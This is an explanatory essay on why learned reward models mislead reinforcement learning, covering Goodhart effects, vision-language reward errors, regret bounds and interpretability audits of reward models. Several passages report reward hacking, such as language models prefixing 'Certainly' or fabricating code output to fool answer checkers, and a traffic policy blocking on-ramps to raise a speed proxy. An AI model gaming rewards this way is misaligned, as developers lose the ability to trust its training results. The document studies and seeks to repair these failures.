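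Optimization makes the error worse. Suppose the arm can perform any trajectory whose embedding has a length of at most 1, and training moves the embedding from (0.5, 0.5) in whichever direction raises the learned reward fastest. The embedding reaches the length limit at about (0.99, 0.13), follows it through (1, 0), and stops at (0.8, −0.6). The learned reward rises throughout, from 0.10 to 1. Speed rises from 0.5 to 1 and then falls to 0.8, because after (1, 0) the arm gives up speed to get closer to the pan. Someone who stopped training before that point would have seen only the improvement in speed.

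Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this rise and fall occurs. They generated many small artificial environments, each with a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. As they optimized the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their geometric explanation matches the example. Optimizing a proxy that points roughly the right way improves the true reward until the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, and moving along that edge can then reverse the gain. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. In about four fifths of the experiments, an imperfect reward caused no such reversal, which also counts against a strong version of the view.

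### What similarity scores overlook

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, supports this view with experiments on agents that follow written instructions. Earlier researchers had reported that rewards from vision-language models helped agents play difficult games, but they had tested single sub-tasks or simplified versions of the games. In the full games, agents trained on these rewards did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

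Huang and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. *State entanglement* means the score depends more on shared words and appearances than on the change the agent caused. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but lead to different states. *Composition insensitivity* means the score doesn't reflect whether the agent completed every part of an instruction in the right order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score just for picking up the tool.

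To test for state entanglement, the researchers reversed the frames of trajectories and negated instructions ("do not do" the task). To test for composition insensitivity, they joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then changed only the trajectories or only the instructions by swapping their order or removing one. The models gave many of these altered pairs high similarity scores, even though fine-tuning had used similar alterations as negative examples. High scores are weaker evidence of failure when the researchers shortened the instruction but kept both trajectories. In that case the agent had done what the instruction asked and something more, so a high score was not clearly wrong.

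They then trained agents in three games. In Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, the instructions led towards mining a diamond. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives very few rewards, 97 instructions guided the agent past enemies and locked doors. In Minigrid, the agent had to touch at least three objects in a set order across a grid of rooms. Two reward models based on CLIP scored the agent's progress. Pixl2R received only the current frame, while ELLM- compared the instruction with changes over the recent trajectory. Each model rewarded the agent for one instruction until the rewards reached a cap, then moved to the next. Small scores for partial matches could therefore reach the cap even if the agent had not finished the instruction.

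The baseline was DEIR, which rewards an agent for observing something new and never uses the instructions. The score is based on the geometric mean of success rates over sub-tasks, and scores can be compared only within the same game.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
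| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In Minigrid, adding the translator's reward to the novelty reward cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9, so the added reward must have drawn the agent away from useful behaviour. Maps of where agents received rewards suggest how this happens. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards over large areas of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the models also missed many successes, which the researchers attribute to abstract graphics unlike the pictures CLIP learned from.

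The Crafter results look like the clearest case of an accurate translator doing harm, but two problems weaken this evidence. On held-out pairs, the two reward models had a precision of 0.98, meaning that only about 2% of the matches they accepted were wrong, yet agents trained with them scored far below agents with no extra reward. The first problem is that the fixed instructions themselves hindered the agent, since they did not cover events such as a zombie attack, so even a perfect translator might have lowered the score. The second is that the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. For ELLM-, the paper reports a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score (normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85, which together would imply a precision of about 0.76 rather than 0.98.

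### False positives and missed successes

Huang and colleagues' cleanest evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives (missed successes) comes from a test that replaced the encoders with simulated reward models, which took the agent's position directly from the game. The agent had to leave through a door in Montezuma's Revenge and also received a novelty reward, here from a method called random network distillation. In the table, learning speed is the area under the total reward curve.

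| Instruction reward added to novelty | Learning speed | Agents reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards near each target as well | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

When rewards could be earned in any order, the agent kept pursuing the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key. It could have earned the maximum total by completing every step, but it settled on a reward that was easier to reach. An agent given no instruction reward, which Huang and colleagues treat as having a translator that misses every success, did much better than agents with either faulty translator.

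That comparison depends on the novelty reward, which was enough to solve the task by itself. Without it, agents always reached the exit when given a perfect instruction reward but never did when given none, which is what they would get from a translator that missed every success. A second experiment removed a percentage of the correct rewards in one version and added small false rewards over the same percentage of the map in the other. False positives again did more harm, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because a tenth of a map can contain many more places than a tenth of the correct rewards.

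The theoretical argument treats the translator's score as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from state s. Let V*(s) be the most it could really collect. Using an earlier result on learning with heuristics, Huang and colleagues bound the part of the policy's shortfall that comes from h:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ · ( E*[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) · (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ] + E_π[ Σ γ^(t−1) · (h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t)) ] )

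Here γ discounts later rewards, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when training relies less on the heuristic. Ṽ is the best value achievable when the reward includes the heuristic. E* averages over the states that the best policy visits, and E_π over those that the policy in training visits.

An underestimate increases the sum over the best policy's states, but at most to its value when h is zero everywhere. If the heuristic is pessimistic, which rules out overestimates, the other sum cannot be positive. A single overestimated state can break that condition, and the learner's policy may then visit that state more often, find others like it, and accumulate error. The two kinds of mistake differ in effect because the bound counts underestimates over the best policy's states, which don't depend on the learner, and overestimates over the states the learner's own policy visits.

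This argument compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that a false positive is always more harmful. It also assumes that the environment gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, that the instructions divide the route into steps without much detour, and that specific states show when the agent has followed an instruction. Any positive score for an unfinished instruction counts as a false positive, even if it rewards progress. The theory does not fully cover ELLM-, whose score depends on the agent's history.

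Experiments with language models support a similar asymmetry, though the kind of false positive also matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal sums and added errors to an otherwise perfect answer checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. A checker that rejected every answer written in English also only delayed learning, even though it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other to fool the language detector, and then both improved at the sums.

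Systematic false positives had worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word before mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they wrote out code, invented its output, and ended up with almost no correct answers. The error rate before training did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did worse than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made strictly fewer mistakes. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models systematically towards answers that were too high or too low.

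Missed successes still harm training. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some domain, a model learns nothing useful there. *TinyV* (2025) found that reducing false negatives in mathematical training made models learn faster and perform better at the end. Developers therefore have to consider the harm a strict checker can do, particularly if the policy rarely succeeds at the start.

### The BiMI repair

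Huang and colleagues recommend giving a one-time reward when a match scores above a high threshold. This is the binary part of a reward they call BiMI, short for binary mutual information. They set the threshold using examples of correct matches, aiming to recognize at least 90% of them. Once a match passes, the system moves to the next instruction, so an agent can't keep collecting small scores.

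The mutual-information part reduces rewards that occur too often. If the previous version of the policy seemed to fulfil instruction l in a fraction p(l) of its time steps, the reward is

r = max( 1[match ≥ threshold] − p(l), 0 )

where the bracketed term is 1 if the match passes and 0 otherwise. If the translator reports "climbing the ladder" in 40% of time steps, including many in which the agent is doing something else, a further report earns only 0.6. The correction needs no labels and adapts as the policy changes, so it can respond to an error that training has begun to exploit. But it can't distinguish a false alarm from something the agent needs to do often.

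In Minigrid, BiMI raised the score of Pixl2R from 12.4 to 37.5 and that of ELLM- from 19.4 to 33.6. The gains in Montezuma's Revenge were small, from 0.142 to 0.162 for Pixl2R and from 0.150 to 0.156 for ELLM-. In Crafter, the scores fell to 8.0 and 9.4 because the frequency penalty discouraged agents from repeatedly drinking and eating, which they must do to survive. The binary part of BiMI alone had slightly improved both Crafter scores.

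BiMI worked best when combined with the novelty reward. The two combinations scored 0.267 and 0.279 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 0.174 for novelty alone. They roughly matched novelty alone in Minigrid, at 57.7 and 56.2, and scored well below it in Crafter, where the translator was still harmful. The novelty reward helped the agent explore between instructions, and the rarer instruction rewards interfered less with that exploration.

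### Why low error can coexist with high regret

A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the problem. It relates a reward model's average error on a data distribution to the regret of a policy that is optimal for that reward model. Regret is the true reward the policy loses compared with the best policy, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

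If the data give every state and action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees that regret stays below whatever level a developer will tolerate. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still lead to high regret. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy. *CriticHack* cites the result to explain why aggregate tests of reward models can mislead.

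A simple case shows why both statements hold. Suppose a robot chooses once among many behaviours with true rewards between 0 and 1. One behaviour is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and makes up 0.1% of the data. The learned reward is correct for every other behaviour but gives this one a 2. The average error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, but the policy with the highest learned reward always chooses the worthless behaviour, so its regret is 100%.

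The policy chooses a worse behaviour only if the learned reward overrates that behaviour, underrates the best one, or both. These errors must add up to at least the true reward lost. If every behaviour has probability at least p in the data, they add at least p times that loss to the average error, so the loss can't exceed the average error divided by p. With 1,000 equally common behaviours, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. Robots can perform far more than 1,000 trajectories, and most of them rarely or never appear in recordings. The guarantee holds only if every behaviour is common enough in the data, and a developer can't tell that from the average error alone.

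More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are linear in known features and learned under the Bradley–Terry model. The standard estimate converges to the true reward when error is measured along the feature differences between the compared options. But for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward yields, on average, at least 0.1 less true reward than choosing the best option.

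### When a guarantee is possible

One way to regain a guarantee is to keep the policy near the behaviour on which the reward is known to be good. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, under which the learned and true rewards have correlation r. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where each gain is relative to the base policy and divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. A policy that spends all its time on behaviour that made up 1% of the base policy's has a χ² of 99.

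If speed and distance vary equally in the recordings and have a correlation of −0.8, the reward from the leaking translation correlates with speed at 0.96. Even so, for a policy with a χ² of 99, the penalty in the formula is about 2.8 standard deviations. The formula guarantees a gain in speed only if the learned reward improves by more than that.

The bound also requires that the base policy at least occasionally does everything the new policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward for behaviour the base policy never produces.

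Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with proxies including average vehicle speed in a traffic simulator, where the true aim was to shorten commutes. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds were associated with shorter commutes. A policy trained only for speed made the controlled cars block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moved freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. A penalty on χ² raised it to −1,150. But the penalty may also prevent a robot from learning anything far from what it already does.

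Another way is pessimism, which lowers a behaviour's score in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is. Without it, the data must cover every policy that training might choose. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, pessimism lets an algorithm compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version of their estimator avoids the failure they constructed.

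Pessimism protects against high scores based on too little data, but it does not supply a missing distinction. In the kitchen illustration, fast trajectories that stay well away from the pan are rare. A pessimistic reward would lower their scores further, and the arm would keep passing close to the pan. Correcting the word "faster" would take recordings that break the correlation between speed and closeness to the pan.

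Some errors also do little harm because they barely affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher-scoring outputs, in a simplified model with exact gradients. Each output affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so a wrong score for a very improbable output has almost no effect.

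This is consistent with the example of the worthless behaviour because the two results describe different situations. The theorem concerns a policy that has fully maximized the learned reward, while Shang and colleagues follow training for a limited time. Their proof also requires the output's initial probability to shrink exponentially as training gets longer. Behaviour that is rare in the translator's data may also be common in the policy, especially if another robot or laboratory produced the data.

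Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. If a policy is much more likely to produce a mediocre output than the best one, an accurate reward can hold it near the mediocre output for a long time. Scoring that output too low can then speed up learning. This is another reason to be careful with partial credit, and it means that which of a translator's mistakes matter depends on the policy being trained.

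### The reply from those who expect scale to help

Defenders of larger models can point out that the game experiments used small encoders in unfavourable conditions. CLIP dates from 2021 and was trained on pictures that look nothing like Minigrid's abstract shapes, and the Montezuma models learned from only about 300 examples. Pixl2R received a single frame, so it had no information about the order of events. Huang and colleagues say that their extremely sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that partial credit can sometimes help exploration. They trained on Montezuma's Revenge for 8 million frames, although earlier work suggests that mastering the game takes about a billion.

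Newer graders process whole videos and learn from failures, and Lee and colleagues used one to improve real robot policies. Karwowski and colleagues cite a study of language models in which optimization reduced true reward less when reward models were larger and there was more training data. The weaknesses with negation and word order may therefore have shrunk. Tests of current models on counterfactual instructions can show whether they have.

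Other parts of the argument do not depend on the encoder's size. The simulated reward models in Montezuma's Revenge and the altered answer checkers for arithmetic contained no encoder, yet systematic overrating was enough to spoil the training in both cases. The regret theorem applies to any reward model with some remaining error. A larger model can reduce that error, but how small it must be depends on how well the data cover the behaviour the policy can reach.

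The leak in the kitchen example comes from the training pairs. A larger encoder trained only on those pairs would still lower its loss by mixing speed with closeness to the pan. Broader pretraining might give it a separate concept of speed, so scale could help indirectly, but the alignment data would still push its encoding of the sentence towards the mixture. Recordings in which the arm moves fast but stays well away from the pan would correct this at any model size.

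Modern graders still have this problem to some degree. *CriticHack* found that training a robot against Robometer made it open the wrong drawer more often, even as its success rate rose. Scale strengthens the policy as well as the translator, and *CriticHack* cites earlier evidence that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more effectively. A developer who upgrades both models therefore can't assume that a translator with fewer errors will do less harm.

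## The view that the translator must be opened and read

Hwang and colleagues thought to swap the colours of the cubes, and so found that their reward model relied on colour. A behavioural test compares scores on recordings that somebody has chosen, so it seldom finds a fault that nobody suspected. A household robot's translator might depend on the lighting, which side of the picture the gripper appears on, or some pattern that has no name, and nobody can write a test for every such possibility.

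People who hold the third view therefore want engineers to inspect the computation that produces a score as well as the score. Some want developers to build translators whose scores people can read from the start. In both cases, they hope inspection will reveal a suspicious dependence, which an engineer can then confirm with a targeted test. The view gains support whenever inspection finds a fault that ordinary tests missed, and loses support if the tools find only faults that people already knew about.

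### The first audits of learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal can be simple even when the means of reaching it are not. For example, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport can predict where the car will end up without knowing each turn it will take.

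They trained their reward functions directly on the true reward, which is easier than learning from people's comments. In the first environment, an agent moved around an 11 by 11 grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward function received one picture from before each move and one from after. A saliency map then showed how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel.

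The map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second picture. This was odd because the true reward uses the first picture to locate the goal, which the agent covers when it reaches it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. They tested this with handcrafted pictures that the game would never produce. The output was close to 1 when there was no goal block. It was close to 0 when there were two and the agent had just reached one of them, and it was a large negative number when there were many.

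An accuracy test on ordinary moves would have missed this, since the learned and true rewards matched closely there. But the fault did less harm than the audit suggested. In a new version of the grid with two goal blocks, the learned reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Policies trained on it still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. The fault would have been disastrous in a grid with an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would have headed for that object.

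Two Atari games gave a similar result. The researchers blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the score display updates one step too late to help, the most important region was the ball. In Seaquest it was the score display. Removing the display made the predicted Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned under the same conditions. With the display present, the figure was 41%.

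Michaud and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can mislead because they treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten changes every output but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs, yet it can change the policy completely. They also warned that the methods may miss a problem, so a clean result could create a false sense of security.

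Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed removing some of the irrelevant differences before anyone looks at the reward. They used potential shaping, which changes a reward r to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after action a, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose an agent earns 1 for entering a goal square and nothing otherwise, and Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. Ignoring discounting, shaping then adds 1 for every step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for every step away. The reward now looks busy everywhere, but walking back and forth gains nothing, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

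Jenner and Gleave ran this process in reverse. They searched for the Φ that made the reward as sparse or as smooth over time as possible, and displayed the result. In small grids, this recovered a simple picture from rewards they had deliberately obscured by shaping. Learned rewards became simpler in some cases but remained noisy. In the MountainCar task, the method produced clear pictures from shaped versions of the true reward, so the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflected real errors. An engineer would have to repeat the process for every instruction given to a translator, since each instruction defines a different reward.

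*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead explains a reward through examples. It pairs part of a trajectory with an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the average reward of each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving earns 2, a viewer can guess that the reward penalizes swerving. Unlike the handcrafted pictures, these alternatives are always physically possible, because the agent reaches them through real actions. A search algorithm chose the alternatives using six criteria, including that they differ from the original in reward but otherwise stay close to it.

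The researchers then trained a small neural network on 800 such pairs, as a stand-in for a human viewer, and asked it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most. The experiment tested only one learned reward in one simulated burning building. No people took part, so it does not show how much a person would learn from the pairs.

### Probes, attribution and patching

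Newer tools examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an output. The simplest is the linear probe. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes how to build one for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The engineer runs recorded trajectories through the network, saves the activations at each layer, and labels each moment with a property of interest, such as the distance from the pan. The engineer then fits a linear function to predict the label from the activations. If the function predicts the label well on new recordings, the property is easy to read from that layer, though the network may not use it.

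In many reward models for language, the last step is itself linear. The model condenses a question and an answer into a final activation vector h, and the reward is

r = w · h + b

where w and b are fixed after training. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the reward. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library around this reward direction and tested it on two widely used models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with about 8 billion parameters. Skywork has a single reward direction. ArmoRM has 19, one for each of its objectives, and weights them differently depending on the prompt, so the library uses their average.

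Concept directions are closely related to probes. The library extracts them from pairs of texts that differ in a property such as agreement or verbosity, then measures each direction's cosine similarity with w. In Skywork, agreement had the highest similarity, 0.34, and adding that direction to the activations raised the reward in a nearly straight line. In ArmoRM, no similarity exceeded 0.08. All six concepts tested in Skywork had similarities between 0.24 and 0.34, including confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. The extracted directions may therefore share some component that has little to do with their names, which makes the Skywork result for agreement less informative.

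Attribution shows which parts of the network the reward comes from. A transformer, the kind of network used here, builds h by adding up the outputs of the attention part and the feed-forward part (MLP) in each layer. Multiplying each output by w splits the reward into one contribution per part. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs of answers.

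Activation patching tests whether a part is necessary. The engineer runs the network on the preferred answer, replaces one part's activations with those from the rejected answer, and measures how far the reward moves. Patching changes the network's computation, whereas attribution only divides up an existing total. Patching all 64 parts takes about 30 minutes per pair on one graphics processor, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution.

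The two methods gave very different results. On a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, Skywork's last MLP contributed 5.60 units of reward, more than any other part, yet patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31 units. Averaged over three types of pair, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and its patching effect was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other parts can compensate for a missing late layer but nothing downstream can replace an early one. An engineer who removes the largest contributor may therefore barely change the reward.

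The negative result has limited support. The study used about 695 pairs per model, but each of the six correlations behind these averages comes from a single pair. A large effect in an early layer also doesn't show that the preference is located there, because patching that layer changes the information every later layer receives.

### Splitting a reward into features

A layer may contain thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the whole activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

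h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c

Each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i is the strength of that feature for the current input. The SAE trains by reconstructing h as closely as it can while keeping only a small number of features active. People or language models then name a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most. Substituting the sum into the reward formula gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i) + constant

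so a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, w · d_i. An engineer can rank the features by weight without running the model again. The reward-lens library includes this method, but Nadaf lists the experiment as future work.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on reward models that had learned from about 102,000 pairs of answers, mostly about safety. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. The researchers looked for the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept 32.

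The top feature, number 1472, shows why feature names should be treated with caution. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its positive score means it was more active in the preferred answers. It may respond to harmful subjects in general, including answers that explain why a request is wrong.

The researchers tested the features as a group by using them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. They then reversed the preferences in 5% of the data and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters.

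| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By SAE features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features picked out the pairs that mattered for safety while leaving ordinary conversation intact. Using them instead to remove the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy to 96.5. This is good evidence that the features track safety in the training data, but weaker evidence about how the original model computed its reward, because each test trained a new model on altered data rather than changing a feature inside the original.

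*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) audits rewards that the auditor can't access. It trains a new network to pick out an answer that a language model gave after reward training from a set that also contains four answers the model gave before it. The network's learned score serves as a reconstruction of the original reward. Across five known reward models, the score's rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

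They then applied an SAE to the last layer of the reconstruction. Ordinary SAE training can lose a small part of h that matters greatly to the reward, so they added a penalty for errors along w. To find the features behind reward hacking, they took examples of a known hack, such as padding answers to make them longer. They flagged any feature whose contribution to the reward on those examples was more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For length, this flagged 22 features, including wordiness, repetition and unnecessary caveats.

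The flagged features detected hacked answers with an AUROC (the probability that a random hacked answer scores above a random clean one) between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and the reward. When the researchers penalized such features in an overcautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

These results show that features can help diagnose and repair faults, but they don't directly support the argument that inspection finds unsuspected ones. Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 examples of each hack before they can search for its features, so somebody must already have noticed it. Shi and colleagues also started with a property they wanted to find. A closer match to the argument would be to list the features that contribute most to a reward, without any examples of failure, and look for ones that should not be there.

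### Applying the tools to a joint space

Such a list is easy to derive for a joint embedding space. If the score is the dot product ψ · φ of a sentence embedding and a trajectory embedding, the sentence plays the role of w: each new sentence sets a new reward direction. Writing φ as a sum of SAE features gives

ψ · φ ≈ Σ f_i (ψ · d_i) + constant

The contribution of feature i is f_i (ψ · d_i), its strength in the trajectory multiplied by its agreement with the sentence. Using cosine similarity divides every contribution by the same number, so each feature's share of the score doesn't change. This formula follows from the algebra of the score, not from a published audit.

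Suppose an SAE has found three orthogonal features in the kitchen robot's trajectories: distance from the pan, speed, and a closed gripper. In the training data, the arm usually moved far from the pan only after picking up the spoon. The encoder therefore places "move farther from the pan" at (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the last number is the phrase's agreement with the closed-gripper feature. The table compares two trajectories, with the constant set to zero.

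| Feature | Agreement with sentence | Strength, close pass | Contribution | Strength, wide pass | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Closed gripper | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.74 | | 0.50 |

The close pass scores higher, and the gripper, which the user never mentioned, supplies 76% of its score. The same method works for comparative feedback, where the translator scores the step between two trajectories. The step from the close pass to the wide one scores 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.24, so the translator treats a move away from the pan as the opposite of what the user asked for. An auditor who saw how strongly the translator matches a closed gripper to the sentence could predict this mistake before finding a recording that showed it. The auditor could then check the prediction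 by recording wide passes with an open gripper.

A real audit could fail in several ways. The SAE's reconstruction error also has a dot product with the sentence, and the constant hides anything that all trajectories share. Beigi and colleagues could protect one reward direction during SAE training, but a translator has a different direction for every sentence, so an auditor would have to protect many at once. More seriously, the SAE may never separate the two properties. If the gripper is closed in every wide pass, a single feature for "wide pass with closed gripper" describes the data well, and the table would show nothing suspicious. The SAE therefore needs more varied recordings than those used to train the translator.

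The formula applies most directly to rewards like the one in the cube experiment. If a video grader ends in a linear step, an auditor could use that step's weights in place of the sentence vector. But the instruction would already be mixed into the activations, so it would be harder to tell which word a feature responds to.

Robotics researchers have applied these tools to policies, as in the progress probes for π0.5. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses SAEs on policies and cites several earlier studies that interpret or steer them. Neither work audits a separate reward model or a space shared by trajectories and language. There may be no published audit of this kind yet, so the best evidence comes from spaces shared by images and text.

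### What researchers find in image-text spaces

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that joint embeddings can be taken apart. It showed that sums of a small set of vectors, called "ideal words", could approximate CLIP's embeddings. An SAE learns such a set without anyone specifying the words.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of four models, including CLIP. Almost every feature responded only to images or only to text, rather than to a concept such as "dog" in both, even though images and captions with the same meaning should lie close together in these spaces. Researchers call this a split dictionary. It is related to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the space even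 after contrastive training.

The features also varied between training runs. When the researchers trained five SAEs on the same embeddings, each with 4,096 features, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16. But 512 features accounted for about 99% of the total activity, and their similarity across runs was 0.92. An auditor could therefore trust the common features more than the rare ones. This is a problem for the view that translators must be read, because the faults that ordinary tests miss may involve the rare features.

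A split dictionary could mean that the SAE has failed to find shared features, or that the space does not contain them in a simple form. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) supports the first explanation. It proves, under certain technical assumptions, that if an aligned space has a split dictionary, it also has one that is not split and aligns the two kinds of input better. Its training method encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) also finds shared features, by selecting features one after another. For example, an image of a zebra may first activate features specific to images and then one for "zebra" that text also activates.

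Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, give evidence for the second explanation. They trained separate SAEs on images and captions, then compared the directions each learned for 65 types of object, such as those that human annotators had marked in the pictures. The image and text directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. A single shared feature would point somewhere between the two directions and represent neither accurately. The researchers instead kept the SAEs separate and matched their features afterwards by which ones were active together on paired images and captions.

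Using only the feature strengths, the matched dictionaries ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a single shared SAE and 7.1% for the group-sparse method. The group-sparse method was slightly better at recognizing the main object in a picture, at 26.6% against 25.1%. Both methods still got most images wrong on each task, so these features are far from a complete account of what the space represents.

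For an audit of a translator, the split dictionary is less of an obstacle than it first appears. The contribution formula needs a dictionary only for trajectories and can leave the sentence vector whole. If the auditor also wants to know which part of the sentence is responsible, a second dictionary can split the sentence into features e_j with strengths g_j. The score then becomes a sum over pairs:

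ψ · φ ≈ Σ g_j f_i (e_j · d_i)

leaving out the constants. Papadimitriou and colleagues use almost the same quantity, averaged over many matching images and captions, and call it the bridge score. It is high when two features are often active together and point in similar directions. A pair like "pan" in the sentence and "closed gripper" in the trajectory would stand out in such a table if its score were large.

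The angle between the two kinds of feature makes a large contribution harder to interpret. If the text direction for "pan" lies 61 degrees from the corresponding visual direction, the visual feature captures only about half of the sentence vector's length. The rest points elsewhere and may overlap with other visual features. Some of that is harmless, since an offset common to all text adds the same amount to every trajectory that shares the same visual offset, without changing their order. But some may come from real associations in the training data. The table alone can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to change the suspicious property in a recording and measure the score again.

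### Translators built to be read

Developers can make a network's last steps readable instead of interpreting the finished network. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with SARM, the model described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They took a language model, trained an SAE on the activations halfway through it, and removed the later layers. They attached the SAE's encoder at that point, froze it, and trained a single weight for each feature on ordinary comparisons between answers. The reward is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight, so there is no reconstruction error.

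A developer can also edit the weights. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, rewards for safe answers to dangerous questions rose, while rewards for other answers hardly changed. Readability did not reduce accuracy in the largest version, which has 4.3 billion parameters. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2.

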